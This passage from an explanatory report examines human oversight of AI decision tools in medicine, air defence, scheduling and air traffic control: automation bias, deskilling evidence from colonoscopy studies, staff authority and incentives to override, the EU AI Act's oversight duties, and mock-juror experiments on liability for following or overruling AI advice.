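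Physicians given the normal advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

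The trial shows that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may be due to normal advice raising scores above what physicians would achieve alone.

Jackson and colleagues found little other evidence that knowing about AI helps. In one study, it had no effect on the quality of decisions, and in another, it made them worse. In the second study, people more familiar with AI also rated the tool as more useful, so they may have trusted it too much. Two studies are too few to conclude that courses make decisions worse. In other studies in the review, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, while telling them how well the tool performed increased their trust.

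*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, however, cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they also receive AI training. This is compatible with the contrary evidence, because a course could help people get more out of good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

#### Practising with a tool that fails

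People may check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 participants an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. Their checks were still incomplete, and this was a small laboratory experiment.

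Medical schools have started to try similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot. A trial that retested working staff months later would be more informative, because the effect of seeing a few failures could fade once the tool has been right for weeks.

Another option is to warn users when they are making a decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three of the six cases that advice contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each piece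 of advice. The researchers calculated the rating from the judgements of three other language models.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that the physicians could use their knowledge better when warnings directed their attention to possible errors. But the improvement depended on other models detecting the errors. If all the models missed the same error, a green light could make the physician even more confident in a wrong answer.

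### Bainbridge's argument

Training can also lose its effect because the tool takes over the practice that kept a skill alive. Bainbridge (1983) set out this problem for industrial plants, and her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine.
2. The operator has to take over when the machine fails. This requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and the mental skill to find out what is wrong.
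3. Both kinds of skill fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
4. The machine usually fails when conditions are abnormal, so the operator has to do something unusual.
5. The operator therefore needs more skill than before automation but gets less practice.

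On this argument, reliable automation may need the most expensive training, because operators get regular practice if a machine fails every day but may get none outside a simulator if it fails once in five years. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills.

The claim that skills fade is the easiest step in the argument to test. How much skill loss matters for AI depends on the tool. A nurse who receives sepsis flags still examines patients all day, but an operator who only approves a machine's actions may rarely perform the task.

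### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to look for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres.

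In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some dates and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

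This fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study compared two periods and had no centres that continued without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. That freed capacity for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

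The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, which is another reason for doubt. If the software helped doctors find adenomas, as many randomised trials suggest, the most natural explanation is that there were fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that using AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. They argue that the same effect could have lowered the results of the groups without AI in earlier trials and made the software look better than it was.

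The decline was also uneven. The centre with the highest initial rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though the difference between the two groups' declines could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall at the next measurement anyway (regression to the mean), and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the result. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for cancer risk, per examination as before.

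Even if the decline is real, three months seems very short to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI. In a published response, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who use AI redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmless only if they can still search well without AI. A reminder might reduce inattention, whereas regaining a lost skill requires practice. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

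### Later studies found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial covered 5,013 examinations and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

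| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. They seem to have kept part of the improvement, but this remaining gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage. Since the AI had not helped them, they may never have come to depend on it.

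The trial is reassuring, but it does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), does not fit this explanation well. It followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, three years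 is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some deskilling, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that some of the researchers helped develop the system.

Together, these studies do not show that a few months with AI usually makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. They also test only part of Bainbridge's argument. The doctors continued to handle the instrument and examine the bowel themselves, so they lost much less practice than an operator who only watches. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand. Bainbridge's concern about the next generation applies to people who learn the job with AI from the start, who may never acquire the unaided skill that these studies measured.

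#### Finding out whether staff have lost a skill

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods of work or simulation without AI, and that they separately audit performance with and without it. Practising on real cases without AI is sensible if patients' care does not suffer much. If the AI finds cancers that doctors miss, simulation is better.

An audit can detect a decline in a group much more easily than in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before the AI was introduced, and at that pace one doctor would take nearly five years to complete the first 820. A test with prepared cases would be quicker, but people are likely to pay more attention than usual when they know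 they are being tested.

### Patriot and Aegis

Training also affects how much a crew trusts its machine. Two US air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, provide a historical contrast. Both can track a target and, in some modes, fire at it without a person approving each shot.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews' training relied too much on routine drills and did not prepare them to supervise the automation.

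Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a different approach on Aegis ships. Crews decide in advance which kinds of target the system may engage and how much human approval each requires, settings the Navy calls doctrine. They practise choosing and changing these settings, and keep the most automatic modes for extreme threats. They therefore have to understand what the system will do before they give it more freedom, and they treat it as a way to carry out the captain's intentions.

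The contrast is only suggestive, because the two systems also face different threats and Aegis crews have made terrible mistakes too. Keeping people in charge of the automation has not always prevented them from misreading the situation. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew survived.

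A hospital or dispatch centre could still adopt the Aegis practice of teaching staff what the tool will do in different situations before they have to rely on it. That requires a provider who can explain what triggers an alert and where the tool performs badly. Such training would have been difficult with Copenhagen's unexplained cardiac arrest alerts.

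## Authority to overrule the tool

Knowing that an output is wrong does little good if the operator cannot overrule it. The fifth premise is that the deployer lets the operator do this, and deployers nearly always say that they do. St. Rose hospital in Nevada said that AI does not supersede its staff's judgement, yet the charge nurse told Hart to go ahead with the fluids because of the alert.

The statement that an operator can override a tool can be true even if the operator has little real authority, because being able to override can mean several things. Technical ability means that the software or machine accepts the operator's decision, for example through a field for changing a risk score. Formal permission means that the deployer's rules let the operator make the change. Practical freedom means that the operator can make it without losing so much time or goodwill that going along with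 the tool is easier. A deployer that permits overrides still reduces practical freedom if it requires a supervisor's approval or a written justification, or if it sets targets that the operator will miss by stopping to check.

Hart was technically able to overrule the alert, since the software could not start the fluids. It was less clear whether he had formal permission. The hospital let staff disagree with the software, but it had also attached a treatment protocol to the alert, and staff who were allowed to ignore a score were not necessarily allowed to depart from the protocol. Scientific American describes how nurses saw Epic's imperfect sepsis model turn into hospital policy. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. Even with a much better model, hospitals would still have to decide who may depart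 from the protocol when the model is wrong.

### What an override costs the operator

Some nurses report that they cannot override the tool's ratings at all. In a survey by National Nurses United, a US nurses' union, about half of the nurses said their facilities used algorithms to rate patient acuity, or how much care a patient needs (*Risky Business*). About two thirds said the ratings did not match their own assessment, and 29% said they could not override a rating they disagreed with. Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company, reports that 40% of nurses whose facilities automatically predict patients' outcomes and risks could not change the scores.

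The union campaigns against many of these tools, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The figures also do not distinguish between a screen with no edit button and a rule against using one. A deployer can change the rule itself but needs the provider to fix the screen.

Where overrides are possible, their cost still affects how often people use them. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation does harm *L*, rejecting a right one does harm *M*, and the override costs the nurse *C* in time and trouble. If the nurse gives all three equal weight, an override is worthwhile when

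p × L > (1 − p) × M + C, or p > (M + C) ÷ (L + M)

With L = 10, M = 2 and no added burden for overriding, the nurse should override any recommendation that is more than 17% likely to be wrong. If overriding requires a form and a call to a supervisor, and these add a burden of 4, the threshold rises to 50%. The nurse then accepts every recommendation that seems between 17% and 50% likely to be wrong, although rejecting it would be better for the patient.

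Making it somewhat harder to override the tool can be justified, because needless overrides also cause harm and having to give a reason may make a hasty operator think again. But a deployer that requires a reason only from people who disagree with the tool pushes them towards agreement, even when the tool is wrong. In an emergency, the operator could at least write the justification afterwards.

Performance targets can have a similar effect without any rule about overrides. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses described answering advice and triage calls for Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. They said managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counted towards a monthly score. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez stayed on the line with a suicidal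 patient for over an hour until the police arrived, knowing the call would distort her average for weeks. Another nurse, fearing a reprimand, held back from comforting a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer.

Kaiser says it does not assess staff by average call time or enforce limits on it. Sanchez, a union steward, had not seen anyone lose their job over long calls. The complaint is also about software that measures nurses, not software that advises them. Still, a nurse who believes calls are limited to 15 minutes is unlikely to spend five minutes questioning a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

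### Who can change the schedule at HCA

Authority can also move to someone further from the work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, examines three hospital tools: Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. The institute is an advocacy body critical of the AI industry, and the report draws partly on focus groups with nurses. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report's opening scene, in which a nurse spends a week looking for someone who can override the schedule, is a fictional composite, but real nurses describe something similar.

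HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed the scheduling software Timpani with the data company Palantir. According to a summary of the AI Now report by 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), a Chinese financial news service, nurses said in interviews that the software had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Wired, reports that about 130 of HCA's 190 locations use it. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit the schedules. Now staff have to report a problem shift to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the staff who made them. Two nurses said that when an appeal is refused, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time.

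HCA replies that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. A spokeswoman told Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, that nurses helped create Timpani and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions". In its magazine, HCA Healthcare (2025) credits the tool with saving nursing leaders hundreds of hours. An HCA executive has written that Timpani reduced the need for expensive contract nurses and that over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience.

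Both sides could be right. If somebody in Nashville can change any schedule, HCA has a human in the loop with full authority. But a manager who knows that Sunday's team is too inexperienced may still be unable to change it. When the decision moves to head office, much of what ward staff know but the software's data leave out is lost. A central team can move staff between units and prevent local managers from favouring their friends, but it would need to answer quickly and trust ward staff about what is missing from the data.

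Bot Mutiny reports that Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, told Wired she had recently worked shifts with four inexperienced colleagues. She said the sickest patients had to wait while she helped those nurses with easier cases. If so, a schedule that nobody on the ward could change also left her without the attention she would have needed to check any other tool. Retzloff and Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri who also complained to Wired about Timpani, are both union leaders, and the union represents only about a tenth of HCA's nurses. It is hard to know how typical their accounts are without figures on how many appeals the central team receives and grants.

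### When two people have the same authority

Air traffic controllers have far more authority over their tools, but it can be unclear who should use that authority. Gaube and colleagues describe an example in which AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path and recommend routes that avoid conflicts. A controller handles one sector of airspace and its boundaries, while a supervisor watches the traffic and workload across several sectors. Both may immediately override or ignore a recommendation, and may disable a malfunctioning tool. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor, and the controllers' heavy workload, as ways oversight could fail.

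Suppose the controllers and their supervisor all have permission to disable the tool, and it starts to recommend routes that solve a conflict in one sector by creating another in the next. Each controller sees one strange recommendation, rejects it and carries on, assuming that switching the tool off is the supervisor's decision. The supervisor could notice the pattern but hears no complaints and concludes that the tool is working, so it stays on.

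If the deployer says only that the controller and the supervisor may both intervene, each is free to wait for the other. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they worked through a hiring example with two people formally assigned to oversee the same system. The deployer could prevent such waiting by giving each person a specific duty. For example, controllers might have to report every unsafe recommendation, and the supervisor might have to disable the tool after the second report in an hour.

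The framework also distinguishes an overseer's capability to intervene, which includes authority, from whether an intervention is feasible at that moment. An air traffic controller is allowed to reject any route, but aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the controller has to find another route in the time that remains. Researchers with relevant expertise wrote this example to illustrate the framework. The example is useful for finding gaps in responsibility, but it provides no evidence of how often real control rooms have them.

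### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and mostly concerns what the overseer is technically able to do. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the overseer understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

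Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives overseers formal permission to overrule the tool. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could include enough staff or a target that leaves time for checks, but the Act does not define it. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator who wanted to challenge a 15-minute limit on calls would therefore have to base much of the case on the word "support", whose meaning is unclear.

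Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, they could show that human oversight is not working in practice. Suppose 500 of a tool's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and staff have overridden only ten. At least 490 wrong recommendations went through. An inspector would then know to ask whether staff lacked permission, time or skill, since the logs would not show the reason.

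#### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Use of AI | Category | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services, emergency patient triage | Annex III (listed uses) | 2 December 2027 |
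| Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and electricity, gas, heating and water supply | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private hospital starts using a triage tool in November 2027 and the tool's design never changes significantly, Article 26 may never require the hospital to give its nurses authority over the tool.

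For medical devices, the European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital's duty to give its staff authority should remain even if the Commission reduces the design requirements.

#### Which tools count as safety components

Whether a power-grid tool is high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the provider determines that purpose. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of areas like user assistance, service efficiency or performance optimisation do not count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new test as narrower. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a component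 still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider describes it as a convenience.

TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests ways to relieve grid congestion, could be hard to classify. A provider of such a tool might call it optimisation and argue that a bad suggestion endangers nobody, because an operator examines each one before using it. If a regulator accepted this, the tool would not be high-risk, and the Act would not require anyone to ensure that the operator can examine and reject its suggestions, even though the provider's argument depends on the operator doing so. Emergency dispatch and triage tools do not raise this problem, because Annex III lists them by use.

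#### The weaker duty on AI literacy

The amendment also weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems in general. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The EU argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary training, but not before December 2027.

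### EASA's levels of authority

Aviation safety has its own rules, which the Commission must write with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in mind. These include the design requirements of Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more precise way to describe how much authority a person keeps. The second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from 2024, uses these levels:

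| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards, alerting the user if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

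EASA's November 2025 proposal for formal specifications covers levels 1 and 2. A tool that recommends routes to a controller would be at level 1B. If it sent the instructions itself while the controller supervised, it would be at level 2B. Level 3B allows for cases where an override would be undesirable, such as when a system has to keep an aircraft safe after its pilot loses consciousness.

Under this scheme, a provider has to decide early how much authority the user will keep. But the level describes the authority the design gives the user, which may be more than the user can exercise on a busy evening. A controller who has no time to question recommendations and accepts them all is in practice working at level 2B with a tool classified as 1B. Since EASA's requirements are generally lighter at lower levels, a provider has some incentive to leave the user a decision in name only.

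### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad tools acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. The policies let a government agency use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot do this reliably, so the requirement gives little protection. But it reassures the public and makes it easier to blame the overseer instead of the agency or the provider. Without the option of promising human oversight, an agency might have to show that the algorithm was good enough by itself, or abandon it.

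Green therefore wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public can review the plan. He was writing about government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, so his evidence only partly applies to critical operations. For example, the pathologists in Rosbach's study were more accurate on average with AI than without it, even though they followed some of its errors.

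Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 26 puts the duty on the deployer. If a hospital assigns oversight to a nurse who has no authority to reject a recommendation, the hospital is breaking the law and cannot defend itself to a regulator by blaming the nurse. This reply is good where the problem is permission, as it was for the Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, but much weaker where the task itself is too hard. Copenhagen's dispatchers were free to ignore the cardiac arrest alerts, but they had no good way to tell which ones were false, so more authority would not have helped.

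Article 26 also does not require the deployer to show that its overseers catch errors. The nuclear regulator's test for manual actions during a fire is closer to what Green wants, because a plant that fails it must stop relying on the human action. The Act's best answer may be Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". On a strict reading, a provider could not lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee. Regulators have not yet applied that reading. The technical standards that could make "effectively" testable are late, and delays to these and other standards led the EU to postpone the rules.

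## Liability for following or overruling the tool

An operator with the authority to overrule a tool may still follow it for fear of punishment. The sixth premise is that nobody punishes the operator for using their own judgement. Punishment can come from an employer, a licensing board, a civil court or, rarely, a prosecutor. Most of the research concerns civil claims against doctors, so it applies less well to nurses, controllers and dispatchers.

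Fear of litigation can affect people who are never sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named a possible lawsuit as a source of stress. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing the responsibility with the manufacturer.

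### Who can be sued, and for what

To win a negligence claim, an injured patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same situation, so a decision can be wrong without being negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts apply this standard to doctors. Under the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The Bolitho case of 1997 added that this opinion must be logically defensible.

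In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury. Under Florida law, for example, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A manufacturer can also be liable for inadequate warnings.

A patient harmed after an AI tool gave bad advice could therefore pursue:

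- the operator, for negligently following or overruling the tool
- the deployer, which as an employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence, and which may have been negligent itself, for instance by adopting an unsafe protocol
- the provider, for supplying a defective product

If Hart had given the fluids in Nevada and the woman had died, her family could have argued that a reasonable nurse would have noticed the catheter, and that the hospital should not have tied a large dose of fluid to an automated flag. A claim against the software's developer would have been harder, because the flag may have been right.

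When an employed nurse is liable for damages, the employer or an insurer normally pays them. But the nurse can still lose their job, licence or reputation.

The operator is also the easiest person to connect to the harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, points out that the cause of an error is difficult to prove when nobody can explain the AI system's output. But the record usually shows the operator's decision with a name and a time. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer can later see that the software found what the radiologist missed.

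### The operator's four cases

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | The patient gets the right treatment, and there is normally no claim. | The patient may be harmed. The operator can point to the tool's advice, but this is a weak defence if there were clear signs against it. |
| **The operator overrules it** | The patient may be harmed. The record shows that the tool had the right answer. | The operator prevents the harm. There is normally no claim, and often no credit, because nobody sees what would have happened. |

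When operators decide whether to follow the tool, they do not know if it is right. If they expect more blame for wrongly overruling it than for wrongly following it, following it is safer for them, even in some cases where overruling it would be better for the patient.

The override calculation from the discussion of authority can include this blame. With harms of 10 for following wrong advice and 2 for overruling right advice, the threshold for overriding was a 17% chance that the tool was wrong. Suppose the nurse also expects blame worth 5 for following wrong advice and 8 for overruling right advice. Harm and blame now total 15 for the first mistake and 10 for the second, so the threshold rises to 10 ÷ (15 + 10), or 40%. If the blame were proportional to the harm, say 5 and 1, the threshold would stay at 17%. The law therefore distorts the nurse's decision only to the extent that it punishes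 one mistake too heavily relative to the other.

### How mock jurors judge the two mistakes

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show how they treat physicians who follow or overrule it, so researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 US adults, recruited in March 2020. Each read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with chemotherapy. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

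Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case, whereas US juries choose between experts hired by each side. These are the average ratings, arranged by the treatment the patient received:

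| Treatment given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overruled | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overruled | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated physicians who followed an AI's dose recommendation 1.22 points higher than physicians who gave the same dose against its advice, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points. Legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase physicians' risk of liability, but participants rated physicians who did so slightly better than those who rejected such advice and gave standard care.

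Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication. The four ratings came in the same order, but the benefit of following the AI fell to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Slightly different wording may explain some of the drop, or people may have become less impressed by AI. In the German samples, the benefit was statistically clear only for the standard dose among the public and only for the non-standard dose among physicians. The physicians were also more lenient overall.

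In the experiments, the patient always came to harm, so the physician had either followed wrong advice from the AI or overruled correct advice. These are the two harmful cases in the four-case table, and in most comparisons people judged wrongly overruling the AI more harshly than wrongly following it. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to respect for AI and how much to hindsight, since a physician who overruled the system had ignored advice that turned out to be correct.

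#### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

In May 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested a more common situation. They gave 1,334 adults two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the other four differed in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

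Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

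Half of the participants found against the radiologist when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong AI, and nearly three quarters did so when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct one, even though the mistake and its consequences for the patient were the same. Knowing the AI's error rates made participants more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Bernstein suspects that people who don't know the error rates think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

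A jury in a lawsuit over an ignored sepsis alert would hear about one alert, which was correct. The nurse's decision to ignore it would look much more understandable if the jury also learned that 85% of the tool's alerts were false, as in the invented hospital earlier. A deployer that measures its tool's error rates and keeps the results can help its staff defend themselves, but the same figures could help a patient argue that the hospital should have replaced the tool.

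#### Reading the scan twice

The same group published a second experiment in March 2026, using two versions of the brain bleed case and 282 participants. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag.

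In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (nearly 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist did two. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from those counts, of about 11 to 33.

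The second radiologist missed the bleed on both readings, so the extra reading did nothing for the patient. Participants evidently still gave credit for the effort, or for forming an independent opinion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the 53% is close to the result without any AI in the earlier experiment. Reading twice seems only to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Nobody has tested whether it helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

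Reading each scan alone and then reviewing the AI's result takes extra time, and hospitals often buy the tool to save time. Suppose a radiologist takes four minutes to read a scan alone and three with the AI's marks already on it. At 60 scans a day, the tool saves an hour. If the radiologist first reads each scan alone and then spends a minute reviewing the AI's result, each scan takes five minutes, and the hospital loses an hour a day instead. If the hospital sets productivity targets that assume three minutes per scan, its radiologists have to choose between meeting the target and keeping their legal protection.

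The extra time may also benefit patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues argue that reading images without the AI first should reduce automation bias. This fits the evidence that experts resist wrong advice better when they form their own opinion first. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's answer. If the order impressed participants, rather than the number of readings, one careful reading followed by a quick look at the AI's result might be enough.

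A radiologist without time for this can avoid blame more simply by agreeing with every flag. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you". The radiologist's caution then causes patients unnecessary scans and anxiety. In the emergency room, it could lead to treatment they do not need, such as a large dose of fluid.

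#### From an online survey to a courtroom

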